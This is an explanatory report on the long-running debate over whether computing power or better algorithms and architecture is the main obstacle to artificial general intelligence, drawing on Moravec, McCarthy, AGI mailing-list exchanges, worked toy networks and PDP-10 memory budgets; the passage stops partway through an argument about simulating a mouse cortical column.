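# Computing power versus architecture as the main bottleneck for artificial general intelligence

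## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have argued since at least the 1970s about the main obstacle to building one. One side holds that computers were not powerful enough, which pushed researchers into sparse symbolic designs quite unlike a brain. The other holds that a thinking machine need not resemble a brain, and that better methods matter more than greater computing power.

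In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) blamed AI's disappointing progress on a million-fold shortfall in computing power, and contributors to a mailing list on AGI debated the question again in 2007. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie has since named Moravec's position "the compute theory of everything", and MBI Deep Dives' *The Compute Theory of Everything* takes its title from him.

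People define AGI in different ways, and the choice of definition affects the argument. In December 2008, Ed Porter, a contributor to the mailing list, defined it by competence, as a machine that can use language, make sense of what it sees, reason from roughly human-level knowledge of the world and solve problems creatively, about as well as most people do. The machine did not have to use exactly the same methods as the mind. Some writers instead require a near-perfect emulation of human intelligence. That definition strengthens the case for copying the brain, because the machine has to reproduce more of a human mind.

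Other people have picked a single milestone, such as the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. But different milestones need not be reached at the same time. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants in a 2009 AGI conference showed little agreement on whether a machine would first pass the Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork or produce Nobel-quality science. This report uses the competence meaning of AGI, with the stress on "full range". That standard is demanding because the abilities of AI systems are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls them "jagged" because a leading system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

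### Compute and algorithms

Compute, short for computing power, covers both speed and memory, and a machine can have plenty of one but too little of the other. Quillian's *Semantic Memory* (1966) described a program that compared the meanings of English words by searching through a web of definitions. Limited memory restricted each run to at most twenty definitions. Quillian estimated that definitions for the 850 words of a simplified form of English would overflow the main memory of computers at the time, a problem that a faster processor would not have solved.

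The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days) does 10^21 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Moravec's million-fold shortfall is six orders of magnitude. Most quantities in this dispute are too uncertain to give more precisely than to the nearest order of magnitude.

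"More compute" can mean more for training or more for inference. In training, developers feed the model examples, and a program adjusts it whenever its output is wrong. Inference is the use of the finished model. Bengio and colleagues report that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They attribute most gains over the past decade to larger training runs. More recently, developers have also improved results by letting a model work longer at inference, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Quillian's program had no training stage. A person, whom Quillian called the coder, built its memory mostly by hand, and the computer did only inference.

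An algorithm is any method by which a system computes or learns. Algorithms include a system's architecture, meaning its parts and how they connect, and its training recipe. Most leading models today share one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017 and uses a mechanism called "attention" to give more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. When people contrast compute with architecture, they usually mean compute versus algorithms in general, so a better training recipe for an old architecture counts in favor of algorithms.

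Researchers can express the benefit of a new architecture or other algorithmic change as an equivalent increase in compute. If a new algorithm matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. Researchers also fit scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grows.

### Two toy networks

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit symbols, links and rules, and reasons by manipulating them. As IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, leaders of this camp, argued that enough structured facts and premises would eventually produce broad intelligence. Their rivals, the connectionists, drew on biology and worked on neural networks that would make sense of information themselves.

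A semantic network is a simple symbolic design with a node for each concept and labelled links between the nodes. Quillian and the psychologist Allan Collins later arranged one as a hierarchy of animals, which the textbook chapter *What Are Semantic Networks?* reproduces. Five concepts are enough to show how it works.

| Concept | "Is a" link | Property link | Links touching the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
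| animal | none | has skin | 3 |
| bird | animal | can fly | 4 |
| canary | bird | can sing | 2 |
| ostrich | bird | cannot fly | 2 |
| shark | animal | can bite | 2 |

"Bird" has four links because it connects up to "animal", down to "canary" and "ostrich", and across to "can fly". Concepts have 2.6 links on average, and the whole network needs nine.

To find out whether a canary has skin, a program looks first at "canary", then at "bird", and finds the answer at "animal". "Cannot fly" is stored on the ostrich's own node, so the program finds this exception before it reaches the general rule that birds can fly.

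Each fact appears once, at the most general concept it applies to. *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a chapter of a psychology laboratory manual, calls this principle cognitive economy. Storing every inherited fact at every concept would double the property links from five to ten. The program would then answer in fewer steps but need more memory. Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 8*, traces the principle to the model's origin in a computer program, since computers had little memory. Langston adds that the brain may not be short of space in the same way.

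Full-size symbolic systems had more links per node than the toy, though not enormously more. Quillian estimated that in a complete version of his memory model, the average node would branch to at least three others. Small differences in that number compound quickly. With three branches at every node, more than 88,000 paths of up to ten steps lead out from a single word (3 + 9 + 27 and so on, up to 3^10), compared with 2,046 for two branches. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense by hand, had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules by 2017, by IEEE Spectrum's count. That is about 16 rules per term, but a typical term may appear in more because one rule can mention several terms.

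A neural network contains no written facts. It consists of simple units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with brain cells, and every connection between two units has a number attached, its weight. The same animals fit into a small one. Take five input units, one for each concept, and connect every one of them to four output units, one for each property. The weights then form a matrix, a grid with a number in every cell:

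| | has skin | can fly | can sing | can bite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| canary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| ostrich | 0.1 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| shark | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

A query about canaries switches on the inputs "animal", "bird" and "canary". Each output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs, and a total above zero counts as yes. For "can fly", the canary's total is −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the output is yes. The ostrich's total is −0.4 + 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.6, so the output is no. The exception written into the semantic network is now a single large negative weight, −1.1. In a real network, training sets the weights instead of a person, starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are right.

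Every concept here has four connections, and the network has twenty in all. One pass through it takes 20 multiplications and 16 additions, or 36 FLOP, close to two for each weight. With a thousand output units, each concept would have a thousand connections, and both the memory and the arithmetic would grow 250-fold. Computing power and architecture are hard to separate because the number of connections per concept is a feature of the architecture, but increasing it takes more compute.

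A thousand weights don't hold as much knowledge as a thousand labelled links, because a link such as "is a" records a readable piece of knowledge, while a single weight means almost nothing by itself. The toy example also simplifies by giving each concept its own unit. In a large network, training determines what each unit responds to, and a concept may be spread across many units. People who compare such networks with brains therefore usually count connections per unit and use that number as a proxy for connections per concept.

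### Degrees of biological plausibility

A system is biologically plausible if a brain could be built or trained in the same way. Plausibility is a matter of degree, and a system can be much more plausible in some features than in others.

The number of connections matters most to the compute side. A neuron in the brain has thousands, while each concept in the toy semantic network has two to four. Most neural networks learn by back-propagation, a rule that works backwards from an error in the output to calculate how much to change each weight. A rule that relies only on the activity of the two cells that a connection joins would be easier to imagine in living tissue.

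The toy matrix also differs from the brain in signalling and wiring. Its units pass on plain numbers, and every input reaches every output. The mailing-list post *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* describes the brain as an electrochemical network of spikes (brief pulses) in which most connections are local and very few run long distances. An engineer could copy the brain's connection count without its pulses or wiring plan, so someone who says that AI needs to be "more like the brain" should say in which respect.

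### Three readings of "main bottleneck"

On the historical reading, the question is what held AI back. Moravec blamed hardware, while some AI researchers thought the hardware was good enough and that unsolved conceptual problems stood in the way. In a later text, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that their view can seem plausible for reasoning but thought it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, which alone was enough to overwhelm the computers of the time. The historical question may therefore have different answers for vision and logic.

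On the sufficiency reading, the question is whether existing methods would reach AGI if run with enough compute. A person can think hardware is necessary and still answer no. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, called the required hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level machine intelligence. He expected researchers to learn the missing methods by studying the brain.

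On the marginal reading, the question is whether ten times the compute would help the field more today than ten times the research talent. The answer can change from one decade to the next, as whichever was scarce becomes plentiful. The 2009 survey addressed this only indirectly. AI Impacts notes that participants' forecasts moved by only a few years when they imagined $100 billion in new funding (a typo made this $1 billion for some of them). That suggests they did not see money as the main constraint. But money buys both computers and researchers, so the result cannot show which they would have wanted more.

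One person can give different answers to these questions without contradiction. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", did so in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. On the historical reading, then, the programs were the bottleneck. On sufficiency, he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. Yet he also wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed. This favours hardware on the marginal question but answers it only in part, because he did not compare the increase with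 hiring more researchers. His answers are compatible because more computing power might speed up progress even if a good enough programmer could in principle do without it.

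## The case that small computers shaped symbolic AI

In the early 1970s Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, was trying to give a computer stereoscopic vision. He used a PDP-10, a mainframe found in many AI laboratories. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that it was far too weak to do this basic job in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system.

Moravec began the 1976 essay with animals. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes separately from vertebrates, and some birds rival the cleverest mammals while relying on different parts of the brain. He reasoned that if evolution had reached intelligence several times by trial and error, building it might be easier than people assumed. But the cleverest animals all had very large nervous systems. He compared a PDP-10 computer with human vision and with the brain's neurons, and both comparisons suggested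 that the machine had about a million times too little computing power.

Moravec argued that the shortage of computing power changed what researchers tried to do, and he called it a "major distorting influence". He wrote that they already knew how to solve most AI problems by brute force, using sheer quantity of calculation, but no available computer could run these solutions in a reasonable time. The shortage therefore "forced" researchers to look for methods that needed less computing, even where nobody had evidence that such methods existed.

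Moravec compared AI researchers to people trying to design an ideal aircraft from first principles. Flight is very hard with a weak engine, as the American inventor Samuel Langley found with steam, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers refined aerodynamics after gaining some experience with bad aeroplanes. More compute would let AI researchers work the same way, by running several crude schemes, comparing them and improving the best. Better software tools would then speed up the next round. Moravec expected the early systems to be inefficient but thought this approach would produce efficient ones sooner than theory would.

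The comparison only works if a brute-force method, the equivalent of the shingle, already exists. Moravec named none at this point in the essay, and such methods are much easier to find for some problems than for others. In chess, a program can list the legal moves, the replies to them and so on, and the rules determine who has won. Nobody had a similar list of the possible meanings of a conversation, or a test for identifying the right one. Nobody therefore knew how to set up the search, and more computing power would not have helped much.

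### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec expected that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power by about 1986. But by his estimate in *Power and Presence* (1998), the computers available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990.

By Moravec's figures, computing power doubled every two years until about 1980 and every 18 months over the next decade. AI groups used these gains to buy cheaper machines and more of them. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of the 1980s. Each researcher still had about 1 MIPS at that point.

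AI research fell behind in computing power mainly because of money, as Moravec explained in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). During the Cold War even outlandish ideas such as AI attracted serious investment, so early AI programs ran on the same class of machine as weapons simulations. By the 1970s AI seemed less promising, and its researchers made do with old hardware while the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers.

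The shortage of computing power was therefore partly a result of AI's disappointments as well as a cause of them. Sponsors lost interest when results were poor, and the smaller budgets then kept the machines small. Having worse computers than other fields also can't explain the failures of the early 1960s, when AI had some of the best computers in the world. To blame hardware for those failures, Moravec has to argue that even the best computers were far too weak, and that argument depends on his estimate of how much computation a brain does.

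In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec generalized from this history that AI improves about as fast as its researchers' hardware does. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware Moravec meant. If progress depended on the typical researcher's hardware, Hanson argued, the field could speed up by dismissing nearly all its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

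Moravec replied with a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A field of 1,000 researchers would then have adequate machines in year 20. If it kept only ten of them and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, it would have adequate machines in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many advances come by luck and a field needs a lot of people trying. He therefore saw computing power as the main limit only when enough researchers were at work.

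Raw speed could also be hard to use. Several AI laboratories received a CM-2 Connection Machine, which linked thousands of tiny processors in a grid. Moravec spent part of a 1992 sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. The program had to keep moving data between processors, which was slow, and none of the half a dozen ways he tried got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS on his desktop computer. He told Hanson that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories got very little use.

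Many researchers did not think they needed more computing power. Moravec wrote that people in the AI laboratories commonly believed the right program could give an ordinary computer any human skill. He thought they were misled by comparing computers with people at arithmetic. Early computers seemed powerful because they could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, but people are extraordinarily bad at arithmetic, using billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. Robotics researchers were less impressed because they were asking computers to handle vision, at which people excel. A single image filled the memory of a 1-MIPS machine, and serious analysis of it took hours.

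### The "small hardware mindset"

In October 2007 a member of the AGI mailing list asked the others to name the biggest technical gap between the AI of the day and AGI. Matt Mahoney replied that, in hindsight, researchers had lacked hardware, but they had not known it at any time since the 1950s. He thought they were in the same position in 2007. One estimate put human memory at 10^9 bits, while the brain had perhaps 10^15 synapses (the junctions between neurons), so estimates of the memory an AGI would need might differ a million-fold. Mahoney was not sure that the gap was real. He listed Cyc among the expensive mistakes people had made with great enthusiasm and no idea how hard the task was.

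Moravec is a counterexample to Mahoney's claim that nobody knew. In 1976 he estimated the shortage of computing power and wrote that early AI researchers had widely suspected their machines were much too small. By his account, the field later avoided the subject because people felt that nothing could be done and feared that raising it would make AI look impractical and cost them funding. A weaker form of Mahoney's claim still holds, since Moravec had only a rough estimate and no way to check it.

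Ed Porter replied within hours, under the initials EWP (2007). He called the 10^9-bit figure an example of a "small hardware mindset" that had dominated AI from the beginning. He argued that researchers who had to fit every model into a very small memory would naturally drift toward "grossly simplified representation" and come to think of it as enough. He estimated that 10^9 bits would hold only about a million nodes and links, including the indexing and other bookkeeping for each. He thought that was absurdly few for everything a person knows about sights, sounds, language, movement and other people. He believed the representations in best-selling video games took up 10 to 40 times as much memory.

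Moravec said that researchers knew what they would run on a bigger machine but could not run it, whereas Porter described a habit of thought in which people stop imagining the larger design at all. A habit can outlast the shortage that produced it, so Porter's account implies that researchers would keep building small, sparse models for some time after memory became cheap, while Moravec's implies that they would switch promptly.

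Porter gave no evidence about what any designer had thought. His complaint was about size, and he was not asking researchers to abandon symbols for neural networks. He had believed since about 1970 that a human-level machine would need something like 10^12 to 10^14 bytes of world knowledge, which he measured in nodes and links.

### A link budget for the PDP-10

Memory tightly limited the number of connections per concept. A PDP-10 could address 2^18 words of 36 bits each, or about 9.4 million bits. If 31,600 concepts, roughly an adult's vocabulary, shared this memory equally, each would get about 300 bits. A pointer, which is the address of another item in memory, took 18 bits on this machine, so each concept could have about 16 links.

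That leaves no room for the program or for labels on the links. Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, stored two pointers in each 36-bit word, one to an item and one to the next word in the list. A labelled link such as "is a: bird" takes two of these words, one for the label and one for the target. At 72 bits per labelled link, the budget falls to about four links per concept. This is close to Quillian's estimate of at least three branches per node and to the two to four links per node in the toy network of animals. At Porter's more generous thousand bits for every node or link, the whole machine would hold about 9,400 of them, fewer than one for every three concepts.

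A dense design was infeasible on the PDP-10. Linking each of the 31,600 concepts to every other takes about 10^9 weights. Even at one bit per weight, that is around 100 times the machine's memory, which could have held the weights for at most 3,072 fully connected concepts. One full pass through the 10^9 weights would take about two billion operations, or more than half an hour at a million per second, and training requires many passes.

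A sparse design need not be symbolic, however. A programmer could have used the same 300 bits to give each concept 13 weighted connections in a sparse neural network, with 18 bits for each connection's address and four for its weight. But a labelled link holds more knowledge than a single weight, so designs built from such links suited small memories better.

The budget also depends on the number of concepts. A system restricted to 1,000 of them could have stored more than 500 unlabelled links for each. Researchers with small machines could therefore represent everything thinly or a narrow subject in detail. But 500 links for each of 1,000 concepts makes half a million, and a team entering them by hand could have given up long before the memory was full.

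It is tempting to set these figures beside Cyc's and the brain's:

| System | What is counted | Number | What one of them holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 budget | unlabelled pointers per concept | about 16 | the address of another concept |
| Cyc in 2017 | rules per term | about 16 | a readable statement, often about several terms |
| Human cortex | synapses per neuron | roughly 8,000 | the strength of one contact between two cells |

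The 500-fold difference between the last two rows does not measure how much knowledge Cyc lacked. A rule such as "every bird has wings" covers all birds at once, and a program can combine it with other rules to reach conclusions that nobody entered. A synapse, like a weight in the toy matrix, means little by itself, and a neuron need not correspond to one concept. Even the number of working synapses is uncertain. Porter wrote in a follow-up, EWP (2007), that he had heard from several sources that only about 1% of a neuron's 10,000 or so synapses were strong enough to be really active, which would leave about 100. He cited none of them, but if the figure is roughly right, the contrast with symbolic systems is much smaller than the usual count suggests.

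### Were researchers forced to use symbols?

Moravec later used softer language than he had in 1976. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) quotes a later passage in which he wrote that researchers stayed with 1-MIPS machines "mainly from necessity, but partly from habit", and from a lingering opinion that the machines should have been good enough. In his exchange with Hanson, he gave lack of money as a major reason for AI's weak computers and, as a minor one, the belief of McCarthy and others that more power was unnecessary.

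In the 1970s Newell and Simon stated the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. That claim does not depend on computers being small, so people who accepted it would have used symbols on a computer of any power. Moravec thought they had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only conscious thought, when most human cleverness is unconscious. If he was right, their mistake was about psychology, and small computers at most made it harder to discover.

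McCarthy had a different reason for wanting symbols. In the late 1950s he proposed a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in formal logic and deduce what to do. A person could then improve the program by telling it a new fact, without understanding or rebuilding the rest. This would be useful even on a machine with unlimited memory.

Researchers could also see what was wrong with neural networks, the alternative to symbolic AI. Small computers had not stopped people from building them. By 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had the perceptron, which, according to IEEE Spectrum, fed 400 light sensors into about 1,000 artificial neurons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of such machines. A simple case shows the kind of limit they had in mind. Suppose an output unit should answer yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and it answers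 yes whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. Each input alone must produce a yes, so both weights have to be positive. But then their sum is positive too, and the unit wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. Neither moving the threshold nor using a faster computer helps. An extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good general algorithm for training one.

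In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Minsky attributed the slow growth of neural networks partly to their need for more computation and memory than was available at the time. He also wrote that symbolic programs improved so quickly in the 1960s that they outclassed the networks. These explanations overlap, because symbolic programs did better on the computers people had, and nobody could repeat the comparison on a machine a thousand times larger.

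Minsky argued that symbolic researchers cared too much about logical consistency and provability, which made their systems rigid. He suspected that both they and the connectionists wanted to explain intelligence as physicists explain nature, with as few assumptions as possible. Moravec had similarly complained in 1976 of "scientific snobbery" among influential researchers who hoped to find the laws of intelligence and regarded engineering as beneath them. Researchers with a taste for elegant theory would favor compact formal systems whatever computers they had.

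AI researchers' working habits also fit this explanation. Moravec estimated in 1976 that a program could run 10 to 100 times slower in interpreted Lisp than in tightly written machine code. Researchers accepted the loss because Lisp programs were much quicker to write. That was sensible if programmers' time was scarce, but it suggests they did not see speed as the main obstacle to success.

Hardware probably had more influence on the choice of problems. Hanson observed that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they saw those fields as limited by processor speed. They chose areas they thought were limited by knowledge instead. This was a reasonable response to small machines, and it filled the field with people whose problems suited explicit knowledge. But Hanson argued that if those problems were limited by knowledge, there was no reason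 to expect faster computers to solve them. Moravec answered that intuition needs enormous computing power as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster hardware would help gather that knowledge faster, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases but repeated that compute was the pacing factor for now.

### What happened when memory grew

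If small memories caused sparse symbolic designs, symbolic projects should have changed once memory became cheap. Cyc is a good test because it ran for so long. An ordinary laptop of 2017, with 8 gigabytes of memory, held about 7,000 times as much as a PDP-10. That is enough for about 2,000 pointers for each of Cyc's 1.5 million terms, or 200 rules per term if each rule takes ten pointers. Cyc had about 16 rules per term. Memory was no longer the limit, yet in 2021 Lenat's team was still adding terms and writing rules to relate them, according to IEEE Spectrum.

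Labour better explains the number. Cyc averaged about 740,000 new rules a year between 1984 and 2017. At that rate, filling the laptop with 200 rules for every term would have taken some 400 years. Lenat's persistence suggests that he valued explicit rules for their own sake. The computers of 1984 may have shaped his original decision, and Porter's mindset may have persisted after its cause was gone, but Lenat had decades to reconsider.

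IEEE Spectrum reports that the US Army is wary of systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and that its researchers are investigating hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI. These researchers have far more compute than anyone had in the 1970s, so saving memory cannot be the reason for their interest in readable knowledge.

OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, gives more mixed evidence. It began around 2009, when memory was already plentiful by earlier standards, and its 2011 timeline projected human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. Its central knowledge store, AtomSpace, was built from nodes and links. The developers planned to connect it to a neural vision system, a program that evolved small programs, and a rule-based language system.

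Mahoney reviewed the results in 2019 and concluded that the parts failed for different reasons. The learning components, a vision system and a program-evolver, never ran on hardware powerful enough to get them past toy problems. The rule-based language system had faults that, in Mahoney's judgement, a larger machine would not have fixed. It was brittle, often could not tell which of several readings of a sentence was right, and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text. AtomSpace scaled poorly across multiple computers, and the developers never filled it with knowledge or integrated the system's parts. This is one critic's assessment of one project, but it suggests that limited hardware explains the failures of learning systems better than those of hand-written ones.

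Cyc and OpenCog were also led by people already committed to explicit knowledge. Researchers who changed their minds as computers grew more powerful would have left for other work, and the neural networks that later overtook symbolic AI needed those more powerful machines. Cheap memory could therefore have changed the field without changing the symbolic projects that survived.

Moravec believed firmly in computing power, but he did not expect AI to resemble a brain. In 1998 he thought that learning systems built for particular situations were much better for robots than neural nets. He told Anders Sandberg, another commentator on his paper, that robots with fast processors do not have to rely on masses of very slow components as brains do. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that when New York magazine interviewed him in 2026, he still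 regarded his 1988 forecast that machines would match human intelligence in about 2028 as more or less on track. But he admitted to one important error, according to a summary of the interview in Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026). He had expected advanced AI to consist of modular programs with hand-coded abilities, and had not foreseen networks that would develop their abilities from data.

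## The case that ideas are missing and that machines need not copy brains

Moravec dated his essay 12 May 1976, and by 29 May McCarthy had written a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy shared the essay's general optimism and granted that the shortest path to machine intelligence might include a million-fold increase in computing power, but he doubted that existing ideas were good enough, even with a far faster machine.

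McCarthy claimed that important ideas were missing and that a machine does not have to work the way an animal does. People who hold one view often hold the other, but neither follows from the other.

### What evolution could not reach

Moravec had written that neural nets must have overwhelming advantages as a way of producing complex behaviour, because every modern animal of more than a few cells has one. McCarthy called this argument fallacious because animal minds evolved, and "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". For example, a wheel on an axle is easy to design, but no animal runs on wheels, presumably because a partly evolved wheel would be useless. Nerve cells outperformed the alternatives that evolved, but this doesn't show that they outperform designs that only an engineer could produce.

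McCarthy suspected that he might have misread the point, and that Moravec was only comparing nerves with hormones. Moravec's essay supports the hormone reading. Just before the disputed sentence, he wrote that neurons are more localized than hormones and so allow a greater variety of signals in the same space. He also agreed that evolution had not found the best designs, and thought there was presumably a way to build something that worked like a human but was vastly smaller and more efficient.

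His reason was that evolution builds in stages, because searching for the best complete design takes too long. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each with two possible versions, which allows about a billion designs (2^30). Designing it as three separate ten-part units requires examining only 3,072 options (3 × 2^10), but the result will probably be less efficient than the best of the billion. Evolution went from molecules to cells to organs in this way.

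This is a problem for Moravec's estimate of the hardware shortfall, which assumed that brains use their neurons reasonably efficiently. He defended the assumption by noting that spare neurons use up an animal's energy, and that the few circuits anatomists had traced looked clever and economical. But an animal can use its neurons efficiently even if neurons are a poor way to do the job. If an engineer could do the same work with less hardware, the shortfall was smaller than a million-fold. McCarthy had no such design, so we can't tell from his argument how much smaller.

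The two men also disagreed about whether modern humans are individually the most intelligent animals. Moravec thought they probably were not, and he pointed to elephants and killer whales, whose brains are six or seven times the size of ours. McCarthy thought humans probably were, though he gave no argument. If he was right, intelligence depends on how a brain is organized as well as on its size. Someone on Moravec's side could answer that a large animal needs much of its brain to run a large body.

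### Running the program slowly

McCarthy called Moravec's claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions "simply false" and suggested a way to check it. A slow computer running the same program as a fast one gets the same answer, but takes longer. If speed were all that computer vision lacked, somebody could run the brute-force program on an existing machine and wait for the result.

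By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 would take a little under two days to fully process one picture. A tightly written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points is about 16 times larger, so it would take 160 seconds. Moravec estimated that the visual cortex is about a thousand such operations deep, which brings the total to 160,000 seconds. McCarthy expected a newer model, the KL-10, to need only 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. He remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable".

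These times are somewhat high. Moravec allowed a factor of 16 because a computer can skip operations on parts of the picture that don't need them, and McCarthy wanted a larger allowance. Even a factor of 16 would cut the run to 10,000 seconds, or to about 33 minutes on the KL-10.

A program working on a stored picture does not have to keep up with the flow of data from an eye, so Moravec's later argument about sensing, in *Ripples and Puddles*, does not apply to this test.

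The PDP-10's small memory is a better objection, but it made the experiment awkward rather than impossible, at least for a program that needed little stored knowledge about what things look like. At 8 bits per point, the picture alone would have taken up most of the machine's 9.4 million bits. A program could have processed the picture in strips and kept the rest on disk. Moravec put the speed of a disk channel at 6.4 million bits per second, so reading the picture and writing back the result would have added about 2.5 seconds to each 160-second operation.

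Trial and error is a bigger problem. The 160,000 seconds are for one run of a finished program, and nobody writes a vision program correctly the first time. A researcher who needed 1,000 trial runs would have waited five years, even with sole use of the machine. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each user about a tenth of it, which raises the wait to 50 years. On a machine a million times faster, 1,000 runs would take under three minutes. Slow hardware can therefore stop researchers from finding a program that it could run well enough.

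The wait is far longer if a program has to learn. Moravec assumed that the eye handles ten images a second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million images a year, which a PDP-10 would have needed roughly a million years to process. McCarthy's test works only for a program whose knowledge somebody can write down in advance. If vision has to be learned from experience, nobody could have demonstrated it in 1976, even with a perfect learning algorithm.

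Researchers could still have tried a learning algorithm on something smaller. At Moravec's speeds, ten operations on a picture of 32 by 32 points would take about 1.6 seconds, so a program could make 100,000 passes in under two days. A good method might show some promise at that size, but if it worked only at a much larger scale, the small test would wrongly count against it.

McCarthy's test seriously weakens the claim that solutions were already known, but it gives much less support to the idea that researchers could find them without faster machines. His concession about the million-fold increase suggests that he saw this.

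### Heavy computation as a sign of ignorance

McCarthy held this view for decades. McCarthy (1987) wrote that AI had "conceptual problems not even formulated". When asked how long human-level intelligence would take, he could only say between 5 and 500 years. He noted that biologists had taken a century to get from Mendel to the genetic code.

McCarthy also thought the answer might look obvious afterwards. In *AI will be simple*, a recorded interview, he said that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the textbook to write would be the explanation of why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". George Boole discovered it 150 years later but missed the next step, predicate calculus. Slow computers did not cause these delays. But logicians can make discoveries with pencil and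 paper, whereas a field that advances by experiment may depend more on its equipment.

The fullest statement of this case is McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general reader. McCarthy wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He said that researchers did not have to confine themselves to methods that biologists can observe, and could use more computation than a person can do.

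McCarthy took heavy computation as a sign that something was wrong. If a computer needs a lot of it to match people at a task, he argued, the programmers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He gave the example of chess, where programs played at grandmaster level but Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, did many millions of times as much computation as a human player. It did so to make up for a mechanism it lacked. People mentally divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then consider how they interact, while chess programs treated the position as a whole. Dividing the position matters more in Go, and programs were still very bad at that game. McCarthy complained that competition had replaced science in computer chess, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

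A grandmaster considers far fewer positions than Deep Blue did, but uses a great many neurons on each. Human chess may therefore take a lot of computation if one counts neural operations instead of positions. Moravec estimated in 1976 that a human nervous system processes 40 trillion bits a second, a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

McCarthy's rule also makes it hard ever to credit hardware. If somebody reached AGI by sheer computation, McCarthy could say that the designers still lacked understanding, and he might be right. But they would have built AGI anyway, so their lack of understanding would not have been the bottleneck.

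His stronger point was that a program can learn only what its way of representing knowledge can express, and he thought nearly all learning systems were very limited in this respect. The perceptron's failure on the two-input problem is a clear example. More compute does not fix that failure, although it does help a researcher try other representations.

### The argument over a mouse's brain

In November 2007 Matt Mahoney was still arguing on the AGI mailing list that hardware needs were enormous. He cited Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in detail. Its basic unit was the cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex. A lecture from *IBM Research's 2006 Almaden Institute Conference on Cognitive Computing* (2006) gives the diameter of a column as about half a millimetre and the number in a human brain as about a million. Mahoney assumed that a mouse column had 100,000 neurons, each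 connecting to about a tenth of the others, and wanted to model it as a matrix with a cell for every possible pair of neurons.

Dennis Gorelik (2007) replied that only a poor design would need the whole matrix. If each neuron has 10,000 connections, a program can list only those. Each entry needs 17 bits to identify the neuron at the other end and, on his assumption, 4 bits for the strength of the connection. He calculated a total of 8.5 gigabytes, about what a PC's hard disk had held ten years earlier.

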